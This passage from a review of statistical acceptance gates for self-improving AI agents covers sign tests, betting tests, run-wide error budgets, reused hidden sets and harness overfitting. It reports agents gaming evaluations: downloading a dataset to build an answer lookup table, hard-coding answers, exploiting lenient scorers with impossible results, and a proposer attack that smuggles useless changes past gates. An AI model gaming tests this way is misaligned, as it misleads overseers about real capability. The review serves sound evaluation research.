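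The simple loop did about as well as the best agent in the comparison, a much more complicated tree search with an average gain of 0.193. The loop's gap was in the middle of the range, so strict keep-or-revert selection didn't produce unusual overfitting over 100 steps. On average, the loop found its best validation score at step 91, so the score might have kept rising in many runs with more steps. Zhengyao Jiang, a co-author of FML-bench, is Weco's chief executive, so the benchmark is less independent of the AIDE² study than the other outside benchmarks are.

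### Longer runs and stronger agents

These experiments are short compared with what a company could run today. AIRA₂ searched for three days, the agents of Toledo and colleagues for less than four, and the one-bit explorers tested at most 50 models. AIDE² ran for eight days, but with only 99 proposals. None of this evidence covers a loop that tests thousands of candidates on the same few hundred tasks.

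The old decline has not yet returned with stronger models. AIRA₂ repeated its test with a newer version of Gemini, and the average percentile rank rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. That gain of 1.6 points is smaller than the 4.2 points with the earlier version, perhaps because there was less room to improve. AIRA₂ warns that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

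In theory, a stronger agent could make repeated selection either safer or riskier. If it proposes more changes that help, a larger share of the promoted changes will be real improvements. But it may also be better at inferring from past scores which details of the hidden tasks matter. No experiment has yet varied the agent's strength while keeping the hidden set and the number of candidates fixed, which would settle the question.

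A more immediate danger is that a capable agent finds the answers elsewhere. AIRA₂ also attempted 20 research tasks from AIRS-Bench, which draws on published datasets, and beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. The developers read the code behind these 11 results and found contaminated data, shortcuts or other unfair advantages in five. On a financial question-answering task, the protocol hid the labels within the experiment, but one run downloaded the dataset's original repository from the public internet, extracted the answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%.

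## Can a gate guarantee that every accepted change is an improvement?

A gate can guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every change it accepts over a whole run raises population performance. This holds even if the gate reuses one hidden set, as long as the proposer learns nothing from that set except which candidates passed. But a gate this strict misses many real improvements. After 50 rounds with 2,000 hidden tasks, it may reliably detect only gains of about five points or more.

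### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

An efficient way to detect a small gain is to run the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and count only the tasks where their results differ, since a task that both pass or both fail gives no evidence about which agent is better. In the invented example, version 8 passed 126 of the 200 hidden tasks and version 7 passed 120, but their results differed on only 26 tasks. Version 8 passed 16 of those and version 7 passed the other 10. If each agent had taken its own random set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the 3-point difference would have been 4.9 points. On shared tasks it is 2.5 points, because a hard task is usually hard for both agents. Separate sets would need almost four times as many tasks to reach the same precision.

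The sign test turns these counts into a decision. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning a task where they differ is at most one half. With M such tasks and n₊ wins, the p-value is

p = Pr(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊),

the chance of getting at least n₊ heads in M flips of a fair coin. For 16 wins out of 26, it is 0.16. A gate that accepts only p-values of 5% or less would require 18 wins.

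That 5% is an error rate per decision, the chance that the gate promotes a given candidate that is no improvement. The run-wide error rate is the chance of at least one false promotion in the whole run, and it can approach 100% over a long series of such candidates.

### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, describes a gate that controls the error rate per decision by treating each test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and runs both agents on one task after another. Whenever they differ, it bets half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. In symbols,

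E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)),

where E is the wealth, λ = 0.5 is the fraction bet, and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The candidate passes as soon as its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5%. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects it.

Eight straight wins are enough to pass because they bring the wealth to 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. A candidate that loses its first task needs at least ten more wins. Version 8, with 16 wins and 10 losses, would finish with a wealth of 0.64. It would fail unless enough of its wins came early.

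The threshold of 20 works because bets on a candidate that is no better than the incumbent are fair at best, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. If the wealth had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible. This holds no matter when the gate checks the wealth, so statisticians call the test anytime-valid. But with an ordinary sign test, a gate that recalculated the p-value after every task and stopped at the first value below 5% would have a real error rate well above 5%.

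If each bet is a fixed half of the wealth, the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the tasks where the agents differ. If they differ on 10% of tasks, that is a gain of 2.6 points, and the gate will usually reject anything smaller, however many tasks it has. With smaller bets, the gate can detect smaller gains, but the wealth takes longer to reach the threshold.

ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, while a loop rewrote their prompts. The main task was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems. The gate reused 40 problems throughout each run, and a separate audit set of 120 problems showed whether each accepted change had helped. ZayxShawn compared the gate with a greedy rule that accepted any higher score.

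In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement that any good gate should find. Over five runs per model, the greedy rule averaged 3.4 promotions per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, of which the audit judged 42% false, and 3.0 with the largest model, of which it judged 30% false. PACE made one promotion in each run, and it was the correct one. With the smaller model, both rules gained about 57 points. With the larger one, PACE averaged a gain of 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

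The other experiment had no planted improvement, and the models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. Over three runs per model, the greedy rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false, according to the audit. PACE averaged fewer than 0.5 promotions per run. The greedy rule's promotions lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't change the largest model's.

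These results show that a greedy rule can do a lot of pointless rewriting, but they are weaker evidence for betting. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in the first experiment and also averaged less than one promotion per run in the second. The small problem set also made false promotions easy to avoid. With 40 problems, a candidate needs a net lead of at least eight, or 20 points, to pass, so PACE would probably have rejected a modest improvement had there been one. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE captured 14 points on average and the greedy rule captured all 18.

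PACE's guarantee covers only one decision. It doesn't limit the number of false promotions in a long run, and it assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the problems used to test it. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and treats the effect of reusing the problems as an empirical question.

### An error budget for the whole run

To limit the run-wide error rate, a gate can set a total budget and spend a little of it on each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose this as a practical substitute for the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. With a total budget of δ, the kth test may use an error level of

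α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Wu and colleagues prove, by adding up the levels, that the chance of ever making a false promotion is at most δ if each test's chance of making one, given everything that happened before it, is no higher than its level.

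The condition on earlier events is hard to meet. The gate must freeze the candidate before it draws the test tasks, and earlier results on those tasks must not have shaped the candidate. Failed and interrupted tests also use up budget, and restarting the loop must not reset the amount used. The candidate must not be able to change the evaluation or the record of how much budget has been used. The patched scoring script in AIDE² would have broken this last rule.

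If the gate draws its tasks at random from a fixed pool and may reuse them in later tests, the guarantee covers average performance on the pool rather than on the wider population of tasks. An agent that has overfitted to the pool scores higher there, so the test would be right to accept it, but the agent may be no better on the wider population, which is what matters to users.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method in a short run that trained an image classifier. Each test used 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first candidate beat the incumbent on 3,941 draws and lost on 954, so the gate promoted it. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points better on the development set but won only 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On an audit set, the promoted candidate was 12 points better than the original, and the rejected one was 0.04 points better than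 the version it would have replaced. Both decisions were sensible, but neither was difficult. The paper's 2026 revision no longer counts several of the original results as certified improvements, because the published error bounds didn't support them.

The shrinking levels make later improvements harder to detect. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at a fixed level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time when it is the tenth candidate tested in a run. A better test could raise that 4.6% to at most 14.6% with the same level and number of comparisons.

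They also simulated runs of 40 rounds in which the best available changes were of this size. A gate with a fixed 5% level made a false promotion in about 4% of runs, partly because a quick first screen removed most useless candidates. The run-wide budget reduced this to 0.15%, but it also reduced useful promotions from 1.3 per run to 0.3 and the total gain by about three-quarters. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones, so the stricter gate was a poor tradeoff in this simulation.

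Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this work and combines a similar gate with a correction for changes in the tasks that an agent encounters after an edit. Sengupta also points out that a budget is easy to exceed by mistake, since one natural-looking schedule adds up to 1.69 times the intended total. But the paper contains little evidence about the gate itself. The system solved four or five more of 52 coding tasks than a control version, but Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of those runs because it took too long. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the gate's run-wide guarantee holds inside a self-improving loop.

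Sengupta's gate also accepts a change if its estimated lower limit on the gain is above a small negative tolerance, so it can let through slightly harmful changes. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on medical software by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, who call the slow decline from such changes "bio-creep". Each update is almost as good as the one before, but after many updates the product may be clearly worse than the original.

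### A guarantee for a reused hidden set

Fresh tasks for every test are expensive. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced REUSE, a gate that can use its whole hidden set in every test. It needs two assumptions:

- **Independence at the start.** The hidden tasks are a random sample from the population, and they had no influence on the initial agent, the development data or the proposer.
- **Feedback through decisions only.** During the run, the hidden set affects the search only through which candidates the gate promotes. The proposer sees no hidden scores, logs or task results.

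The gate applies the sign test to each candidate. To handle adaptive dependence, it counts the possible histories of promotions, much as Bertran and colleagues do for one-bit feedback, and divides its error budget among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ_{t,p} = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] × 1/[C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

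where α is the run-wide error rate. The first two fractions divide the budget among rounds and among possible numbers of promotions. In the last fraction, C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, and K^(p+1) covers the choice of winner in each of those rounds and the candidates in the current one. Half of each share pays for the sign test, and the other half pays for a lower limit on the size of the gain.

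Sun and colleagues prove that if a proposer satisfies the two assumptions, then with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The theorem covers selection within a round, repeated testing and adaptive dependence at once.

### How large a gain can the gate detect?

The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

Δ_min = √(2d ln(2/δ_{t,p}) / n),

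where n is the number of hidden tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two agents differ. Suppose the loop has reached round 50 with three earlier promotions, tests one candidate per round and allows a total error of 5%. There are C(49, 3) = 18,424 possible histories with three promotions, so

δ = 0.05 / (2,550 × 20 × 18,424) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

With 2,000 hidden tasks, if the agents differ on 10% of them, the smallest detectable gain is about 4.9 points. The candidate would have to win about three-quarters of the 200 tasks where they differ. In round 1, a gain of 2.3 points would have been enough.

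With 100 hidden tasks, the formula gives a threshold of 22 points. Two agents that differ on 10% of tasks can be at most 10 points apart, so no such candidate could pass. The gate would require at least 36 straight wins, but the agents would differ on only about ten tasks.

The next table applies the same approximation to gates with weaker guarantees, again for round 50 and agents that differ on 10% of tasks.

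| Guarantee | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% error for this decision only | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 5% error for the run, new tasks for every test | Impossible | 6.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 5% error for the run, one reused set | Impossible | 9.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

The middle row looks better than the last, but it requires 50 times as many tasks by round 50. If 2,000 tasks were split across 50 rounds without reuse, each test would have 40 tasks, and no candidate in this example could pass.

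With 2,000 tasks, none of the three gates would reliably detect a one-point gain, the average size of the promotions in AIDE². Under REUSE, detecting a one-point gain in round 50 would take about 49,000 tasks.

A tighter proof would not remove the need for a rising standard of evidence. Sun and colleagues describe an attack in which the proposer attaches a random, useless change to each small real improvement. The proposer learns from the promotions which useless changes happen to score well on the hidden set, then combines these into one candidate with no real gain. The attack succeeds against a broad class of gates that compare a test statistic with a threshold, unless the threshold rises with the number of promotions at roughly the rate REUSE uses. It assumes scores that can take many values, so it doesn't show that every pass/fail gate needs a rising threshold.

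### Why an even split did worse

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in their 200-round pipeline-tuning loop, with up to eight proposals per round. The pipeline had to predict from map data whether a patch of forest was one particular type. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the proposals, and each method ran 30 times. The table gives results for a hidden set of 2,000 examples, with gains measured on separate data.

| Gate | Final gain | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Worst single promotion |
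|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy best of eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | −0.89 points |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | −0.34 points |
| 5% split evenly over all possible tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | +0.86 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | +1.20 points |

The even split divided its 5% among 1,600 possible tests, eight in each of 200 rounds, so each candidate had to pass at the 0.003% level. Most proposals changed only one or two settings and couldn't produce a large enough gain. Ten of the 30 runs made no promotions.

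REUSE did much better mainly because it made fewer, larger submissions. The proposer kept improving a draft on 20,000 development examples, and the gate tested the draft on the hidden set only once it had a clear lead on those examples, which happened about four times per run. With so few tests, the gate could also use somewhat more lenient significance levels. For example, on the fourth test after three promotions, the sign test had a level of 0.006%, about twice that of the even split. REUSE promotions raised performance by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the greedy rule.

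A version of REUSE that tested one small edit on the hidden set in every round made only 1.0 promotion per run, fewer than the even split. The history-counting formula therefore doesn't explain REUSE's advantage. A loop with any strict gate can probably do better by collecting several small apparent improvements and testing them together on the hidden set. But the guarantee then covers only their combined effect, so some of the accepted edits may be harmful.

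### What false promotions cost

Although the greedy rule made false promotions, its average gain matched that of REUSE. Its median gain was slightly higher, at 7.2 points against 6.9, but four unusually good runs raised the REUSE average. With 10,000 hidden examples, both rules gained 7.19 points, and again only the greedy rule made false promotions.

False promotions did little harm here. Even the worst one lowered performance by less than a point, and the rest of the search offered plenty of chances to make up the loss. The proposer could also undo a bad change by setting the learning rate or another option back to its earlier value. Undoing a change is harder when an agent rewrites its own code, because later edits may depend on that change.

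Accepting changes that aren't improvements may do more harm in other loops. When real improvements are rare, harmful accepted changes can outweigh useful ones, as they did for the smallest model in the PACE experiments. Changes with no effect still add code that someone has to maintain. A company that deploys each new version to customers also has more to lose from a temporary decline than a research group that uses only the final agent.

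A per-decision test may be a reasonable compromise for a group that can audit the final agent and return to an earlier version. With 10,000 hidden examples, the 5% paired test had the highest average gain in the trial, 7.23 points, and made three false promotions in 30 runs. Its lead over REUSE could easily be due to chance. Run-wide control makes more sense when a single bad update would do serious harm.

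All this evidence about REUSE comes from one classification dataset. Running a coding agent on 2,000 long tasks can be very expensive, whereas testing a classifier on thousands of examples is cheap. The trial also had more than enough development data to identify good drafts. When Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the first screen, the hidden test became more useful, rejecting all nine submitted candidates that were not improvements over ten runs. Without the hidden test, the loop made six false promotions, though final performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

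### Reporting the gain

Even when every promotion improves the agent, a gate can overstate the size of the gain. REUSE therefore calculates a lower limit on the total gain by comparing the current agent directly with the original one. In the trial, this limit averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 hidden examples, when the real gain averaged 7.0. With 10,000 examples, it averaged 5.3 points, when the real gain averaged 7.2. The limit was below the real gain in all 60 runs. Adding up separate limits for each promotion gave much weaker results, 0.9 and 2.7 points, because every comparison needs its own margin for error.

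*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses only the reported score. Its method, SIREN, runs after the search has ended, so it doesn't decide which changes to keep. SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a new pool of test questions. It then repeatedly splits the pool in half, weights the candidates by their scores on one half and measures their weighted average score on the other. Using separate halves keeps lucky scores in the weighting step from inflating the reported score.

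The experiments covered maths and law questions, eleven language models and two prompt-search methods. The winner's score on the pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

These figures probably overstate the winner's curse. The reference value uses SIREN's own weighting, which barely favours the best candidate. A candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference value is close to the average of the whole shortlist. Part of the gap between the winner's score and the reference value therefore exists because the winner really is better than the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap mixes error with differences between reporting rules. A team that plans to deploy only the winner would learn more by testing it on fresh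 questions.

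## What can a gate miss even when its hidden set is large and fresh?

A gate can miss any harm that its hidden tasks don't trigger or its scoring doesn't count. Even a guarantee like REUSE's covers only one score, averaged over the task distribution that the hidden set is drawn from.

Suppose that 95% of the hidden tasks in the invented example have clean datasets and 5% have messy ones. A patch that drops the checks for corrupted data raises the pass rate by 4 points on clean datasets and lowers it by 10 points on messy ones. Its gain in population performance is

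0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 points.

For a user whose datasets are 40% messy, the same patch changes the pass rate by

0.60 × 4 − 0.40 × 10 = −1.6 points.

With a million hidden tasks, the gate would measure the 3.3 points almost exactly and promote the patch. That would be the right decision for the tasks the gate tests, but this user would still be worse off.

### Do improved harnesses work on new tasks?

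The evidence is mixed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training tasks for rewriting the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. They rewrote the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering, starting from one that had only a command-line tool. The average pass rate of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The researchers concluded that the method had severely overfitted to the training tasks.

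That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Each model made 68 attempts, two per task, so these changes amount to about one attempt per model. If the old and new harnesses had different results on 20% of attempts, the standard error would be about 5 points for one model and at best 3 for the average across models, so the test could have missed a real gain of 5 points.

The method may also have produced little gain to transfer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let it search on all 89 tasks and scored it on the same ones, and the average first-attempt pass rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Giving the original agent five attempts per task, and using the tests to pick a successful one, reached 82.0%. A gate that compares only two harnesses can't show that the computing budget would have been better used on repeated attempts.

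HarnessCompass had better results. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let it learn from 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested the final harness on the other 450. GPT-5.4 solved 51.6% of those with the starting harness and 60.4% with the final one. Agentic Harness Engineering reached 54.7%.

HarnessCompass has no hidden set. It accepts a new version if the score rises on the same 50 tasks, but it restricts what an edit may contain. The proposer's instructions ban task names, test names and code triggered by words found only in particular tasks. Before each edit, the proposer must check whether the change would help with a software library it has never seen.

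The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. With the content rule alone, the harness solved 62.0% of the 50 visible tasks and 58.4% of the unseen ones. They then let the agent report its own difficulties with the harness, which raised the visible score to 66.0% but lowered the unseen one to 55.8%. Finally, they added a step that edits different parts of the harness separately and merges the useful changes. The visible score stayed at 66.0% while the unseen one rose to 60.4%, so two harnesses with the same visible score differed by 4.6 points on unseen tasks.

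These tasks were new, but most came from familiar software projects. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only twelve projects, and 231 of the tasks come from Django.

Xu (2026) tried a broader mixture of tasks in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. In each of five rounds, an agent attempted 60 fresh tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then read the logs and rewrote its own harness. The loop accepted any version that ran properly and stayed within a limit on new lines of code, regardless of its score.

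On unseen tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. It had added a rule that deleted old messages, including users' requests, when the conversation grew long. The agent then needed more steps to finish its tasks. Luna wrongly treated the extra steps as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A gate that compared scores would probably have rejected at least some of these changes.

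| Study | Tasks behind the edits | How the loop chose versions | Change on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, three models | 45, reused | Best score on 10 separate tasks | 0.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 50, reused | Content rule and a higher score on the same 50 | +8.8 points |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol | 300, each used once | Any working version within the line limit | +5.0 points |

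The studies differ in too many ways to show which design transfers best. The starting harness may matter as much as the selection rule. Wang and colleagues found no gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but in Xu's study GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 18 points on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. Xu's starting harness had only 49 lines of code and no limit on how long a command could run or how much text it could return, so it had obvious faults to fix.

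Those fixes also explain most of the gain on other benchmarks. On five that were not used in the rewriting, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points on average, but most of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, where its score rose from 34% to 90%. With the starting harness, search results there often overflowed the model's input limit, causing 65 tasks to end in an error. With the new harness, which shortened long outputs, the model solved 57 of those tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

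### Shortcuts that work on a whole benchmark

Hidden tasks are good at catching memorised answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents wrote software that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. The agents could see the evaluation data, and OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its code in each of three runs, while Claude Code wrote none. The memorisation disappeared in a second study, which added a held-out test set, removed the correct answers from failure reports, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The researchers made all four changes at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to the hidden set alone, but memorised verse numbers would be of little use on new recordings.

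A benchmark-wide shortcut is harder to catch because it also works on the held-out tasks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. Many answers depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars, and 95.2% of the statements that give such units are followed by a table on the next line of text. A harness could therefore include an instruction to look for units just above each table. This would help on new questions about the same documents but might fail on documents with another layout.

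Their method, CHASE, changes the format of a benchmark while keeping its questions and answers. Each round has four steps:

1. A proposer rewrites the harness to raise its score.
2. A second agent, the challenger, looks for a format change that removes as much of the gain as possible. It might move documents between folders or reorder the fields in a tool's output.
3. Automatic checks confirm that the tasks, answers and scoring are the same. The loop then measures the loss again on fresh tasks.
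4. If the loss is confirmed, the new format joins an archive. Later harnesses must keep most of their gain in every archived format.

For a harness H, a starting harness H₀ and a changed format b, the lost gain is

Δ_b = [R(H) − R(H₀)] − [R_b(H) − R_b(H₀)],

where R is the score in the original format and R_b the score in the changed one. The starting harness is in the formula because a new format can make the tasks harder for any agent.

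In the first round on OfficeQA, the new harness beat the starting one by 8.2 points. After the challenger changed how search results labelled the text around tables, the new harness scored 5.1 points below the starting one. The limit on lost gain was 5 points, so CHASE discarded it. By the third round, CHASE had found a harness that gained 4.1 points and stayed within the limit.

The most quoted comparison uses 21 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. CHASE gained 11.43 points over the starting harness in the original format and 10.48 after the issue formatting and the order of fields in tool outputs changed. HarnessEvolve, a rival method, gained 8.57 points in the original format but only 3.81 after the changes.

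This is weak evidence. Each harness had 105 attempts, five per task, so one attempt is worth 0.95 points. HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness fell by 4.76 points because it had four fewer successes and the starting harness had one more. CHASE scored the same in both formats, so its small loss comes entirely from the starting harness's extra success. CHASE also had to retain its gain under this format change before selection, whereas HarnessEvolve had never encountered it.

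An artificial benchmark with planted shortcuts gave clearer results. On its 208 test tasks, HarnessEvolve scored 93.6% with the shortcuts and 18.3% without them. CHASE scored 87.2% and 38.3%, and the starting harness scored 81.9% and 15.2%. CHASE's lead without the shortcuts is too large to be due to chance. The experiment shows that CHASE can reduce dependence on shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in real benchmarks.

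Varying the format requires running every candidate and the starting harness in every archived format, and confirming each new format on fresh tasks. On OfficeQA, Zhu and colleagues set aside 121 of the 246 questions for finding and confirming format changes. They also prove a bound on how much gain a harness could lose if all shortcuts were removed, but with two formats and 21 tasks, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 129 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 3,500 tasks.

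The designer must also decide what counts as a shortcut. If a company's documents always put units above the table, a harness that looks for them there is well suited to the job, but CHASE would penalise it if the designer treated the layout as irrelevant to the task.

### Scorers that measure the wrong thing

A hidden set is of little use if every version already gets full marks. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent whose gate compares versions on visible tasks, held-out tasks and cost. In the one full test of a change the system had written for itself, the candidate added four pieces of advice from earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. It scored 0.944 on the visible tasks, against 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The gate rejected the candidate because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5.

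The held-out comparison could have revealed a serious decline, but no candidate could have shown an improvement on it. Harder tasks would leave some room for scores to rise, but those scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

A loophole in the scoring program can do more damage. The Infinity Machine's agents exploited lenient scorers in four incidents, usually within a single round:

- On a task to build the smallest neural network that could add 10-digit numbers, an agent turned four adjustable weights into fixed constants and reported a network with one parameter. Strict counting gave five.
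- On a quantum-coding problem, the partial-credit formula gave an unconfirmed solution a higher score than a confirmed one.
- In a search for planets that dim their stars as they pass in front, agents reported dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star can't lose more than 100% of its light.
- After a revision of the planet scorer, an agent noticed that it placed no cap on events seen only once or twice. It submitted 279 of them.

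Fresh hidden data doesn't necessarily help with such loopholes. For mathematical tasks with an exact checker, the system computes the private score by running the same checker again, so an exploit that passes the first time will also pass the second. Ganesan notes that the incidents resemble reports of agents gaming the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Another fault involved no gaming. In one run, an agent chose a research problem and wrote its scoring program. The goal was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring scale in the wrong order, so a method with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the search would have treated it as a step backwards.

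Three safeguards missed the error. The system checked the program on known cases, a second agent tried to fool it with 23 invalid solutions, and a third agent wrote its own checker. They all tested whether the program could recognise a valid solution and count its comparisons, but not whether better solutions got higher scores. Ganesan proposes adding that test. Two known solutions of different quality are enough to run it, though it would catch only this kind of fault.

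Reading the agents' notes is another check that takes little work. In two of the four gaming incidents, the agent had described the loophole in its own notes or final message before Ganesan saw it in the scores. But this works only when agents are candid about what they are doing.

### Good averages with bad parts

An average can hide a serious failure even when the scorer is correct. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions where fires are rare, so an obvious fix was to lower its predictions. But this made the model worse in boreal forests, which do burn.

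In the clearest run, the agent produced two serious candidates. The first had a global score of 0.6774 but reduced the boreal score by 0.086. The second had a global score of 0.6767 and reduced the boreal score by only 0.004. A separate language model reviewed the regional results, and the loop accepted the second candidate.

The choice seems sensible, but the example is less dramatic than it looks. Srinivasan and Paragiri say that the two global scores differ by less than the noise and that neither supports a claim of improvement over the baseline, so a gate that required a convincing gain would have rejected both. The evidence also comes mainly from one run, so it doesn't show how often a regional review would change the outcome.

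*SpecBench* shows a larger gap between individual tests and the finished product. Its visible tests check features one at a time, while its hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, and another might group the rows of one table. A hidden test would join the tables, group the result and then filter it. The specification requires all of this, so a correct program should pass both kinds of test.

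Every leading agent earned a nearly perfect visible score, but many of the programs failed when their features had to work together. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it is a rough guide to the risk.

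The agents in SpecBench selected their work by the visible score, so these results don't measure how a hidden gate performs, but they do suggest that a gate needs hidden tests that combine features. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Fresh tests of single features would expose that program, but a program whose features fail only in combination could still pass them.

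Checking results by category can produce false alarms. Suppose 2,000 hidden tasks fall into 20 equal categories, and a harmless patch changes the result on 10% of tasks, with gains and losses equally likely. The chance that at least one category's score falls by 5 percentage points or more is nearly 80%, so a gate that rejected every patch with such a drop would reject most harmless patches of this kind. It is better to name a few critical categories before the run and give each enough tasks for a reliable comparison.

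This also requires knowing which categories matter. After the main part of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol revised its harness for a new benchmark while rerunning 20 older tasks it had already solved. One new rule made a category of tasks impossible on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, and the score there fell from 47% to 38%. None of the older tasks that the agent reviewed for that revision belonged to the category, so no breakdown of the results could have revealed the problem before the loop accepted the change.

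### Letting the evaluator change

If a fixed test becomes too easy or too narrow, the loop can improve the test as well as the agent. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine does this by evolving agents that write papers, proofs or code alongside agents that judge the work. The judges stay fixed between checkpoints, so all candidates in the same period face the same standard. At a checkpoint, the system tests possible replacement judges on an anchor, a fixed set of real examples with known answers. It ranks them cautiously, by a lower confidence limit on their accuracy, and keeps the current judge if there is a tie.

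When the system replaces its judge, it erases the old judge's scores and re-evaluates some earlier agents. In a comparison that kept the old scores, the new judge hardly changed the ranking. To limit repeated evaluations, the system places each checkpoint after twice as many evaluations as the last. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, checkpoints would come after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Even if the system replaced the judge and repeated all earlier evaluations at every checkpoint, it would add only 1,023 evaluations. Replacing the judge after every evaluation could add about 500,000.

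For writing papers, the method beat a version with fixed judges after searches of about the same length. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from its writer and 21.8% of those from the other version's writer. One reviewer came from the method itself, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. All the reviewers were AI systems, so this doesn't establish that the papers contained better science. On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent had a higher average score than a hand-built one, 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, but it earned full marks less often.

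The main drawback of changing the judge is that scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. If an agent scores 60% with an early judge and 55% with a later one, it may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. Iacob and colleagues could show progress in paper writing only because they scored all the writers with the same panel. The anchor provides some continuity, but only for the qualities that its known answers measure. If the loop keeps choosing judges by their results on the anchor, those results also become subject to selection bias.

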